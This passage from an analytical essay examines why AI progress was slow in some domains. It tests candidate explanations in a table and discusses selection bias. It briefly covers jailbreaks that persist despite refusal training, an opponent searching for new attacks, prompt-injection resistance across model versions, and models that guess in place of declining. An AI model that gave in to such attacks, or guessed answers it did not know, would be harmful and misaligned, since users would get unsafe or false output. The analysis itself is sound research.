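In the table, "Yes" means that an explanation correctly classifies a case as fast or slow. For example, mathematics has no opponent and was fast, so the opponent explanation gets a "Yes" for mathematics.

| Proposed cause of slow progress | Mathematics | Computer use | Image classifiers | Jailbreaks | Recalling facts | Guessing | Robot handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
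| One attempt is hard to check | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Success means showing that no failure remains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| An opponent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Data that developers can't generate | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A goal near perfection | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| A cost to usefulness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
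| Too little effort | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Little gain from general ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| No cheap practice that carries over | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |

No single cause explains every case. General ability fits the cases well, but the fit is partly circular because Ren and colleagues' general score includes two mathematics benchmarks, so mathematics was bound to rise with it. Saying that a domain gained little from general ability is also closer to describing slow progress than to explaining it.

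Two causes together can explain all seven cases. Slow progress on classifiers, jailbreaks and guessing could be explained by fixes that make models less useful, and slow progress on recall and robots by missing data. This pairing is plausible, but it amounts to saying that different domains were slow for different reasons.

### Practice that carries over

The explanation in the last row of the table combines several of the others. Under this explanation, a domain moves quickly when developers can easily generate practice that carries over to the cases that matter. Generating practice is easy only if attempts are easy to produce and check, so the explanation includes verifier's law. It also requires the practice to carry over, which obscure facts fail to do because learning one answer doesn't help with the next.

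Two results from outside the seven cases fit the combined account. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that, within six months, the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A game can be replayed endlessly with few resources and gives a clear result. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate that work. Verifier's law fits both results equally well, though, so they don't favour the combined account over it.

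Easy practice makes fast progress possible, but guessing shows most clearly that a company also has to want the result. Models were easy to train to decline questions, and the training carried over to new questions well enough to remove many errors. Yet some models still guessed freely years after developers had identified the problem, probably because declining more often means losing some correct answers and popular tests gave little credit for it.

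Jailbreaks pose a different problem for the explanation, because OpenAI's own searches still found new ones even though GPT-6 Astra's practice at refusing evidently carried over to unfamiliar attacks. A model can improve against almost every attack and still be vulnerable to a few, so the explanation must also include an opponent who looks for those few.

The robot gains of 2026 also require a broader definition of practice, because they came largely from models that had learned from text, pictures and work on computers. Few people in 2024 would have called that training practice for robots, and if the definition is broadened after each surprise, it can fit any outcome.

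Calling a domain slow because practice didn't "carry over" also explains little if slow progress is the only evidence for it. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring carry-over early, in small experiments. Schmidt and colleagues did so by testing a robust classifier on new pictures, and Emukpere and colleagues by moving familiar objects to unfamiliar places. Results like these could support a forecast before anyone spends heavily on a domain.

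### Cases chosen by their outcome

These comparisons rest on seven cases, five of which were chosen because they were slow. Choosing cases this way would leave out domains that had an opponent or too little data but improved quickly anyway, so readers could mistake a common feature of AI problems for a cause of delay.

With so few cases, chance can also produce an impressive fit. An explanation that got each case right or wrong by the toss of a coin would fit at least five of the seven with a probability of 29/128, or about 23%. If nine such explanations were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be

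1 − (99/128)⁹ ≈ 90%

Two of the table's nine rows have five or more "Yes" entries, which is no more than one would expect from coin tosses. This figure is only a rough guide because the rows overlap. The cases also overlap, since classifiers and jailbreaks both involve attackers searching for weak points, and recall and guessing come from the same tests. Changing one thing at a time, such as giving a model access to search, therefore provides better evidence than counting matches in the table.

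A fairer test would start from all the weaknesses that developers named in their release documents in one year. Before the outcomes were known, researchers would rate how easily models could practice each task, whether gains would carry over to other tasks, whether there was an opponent, and how much a fix would reduce usefulness. They would then wait at least three years. Some cases would be hard to fit to the explanation. Prompt injection has an opponent, for example, yet OpenAI's models became much better at withstanding known attacks between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.
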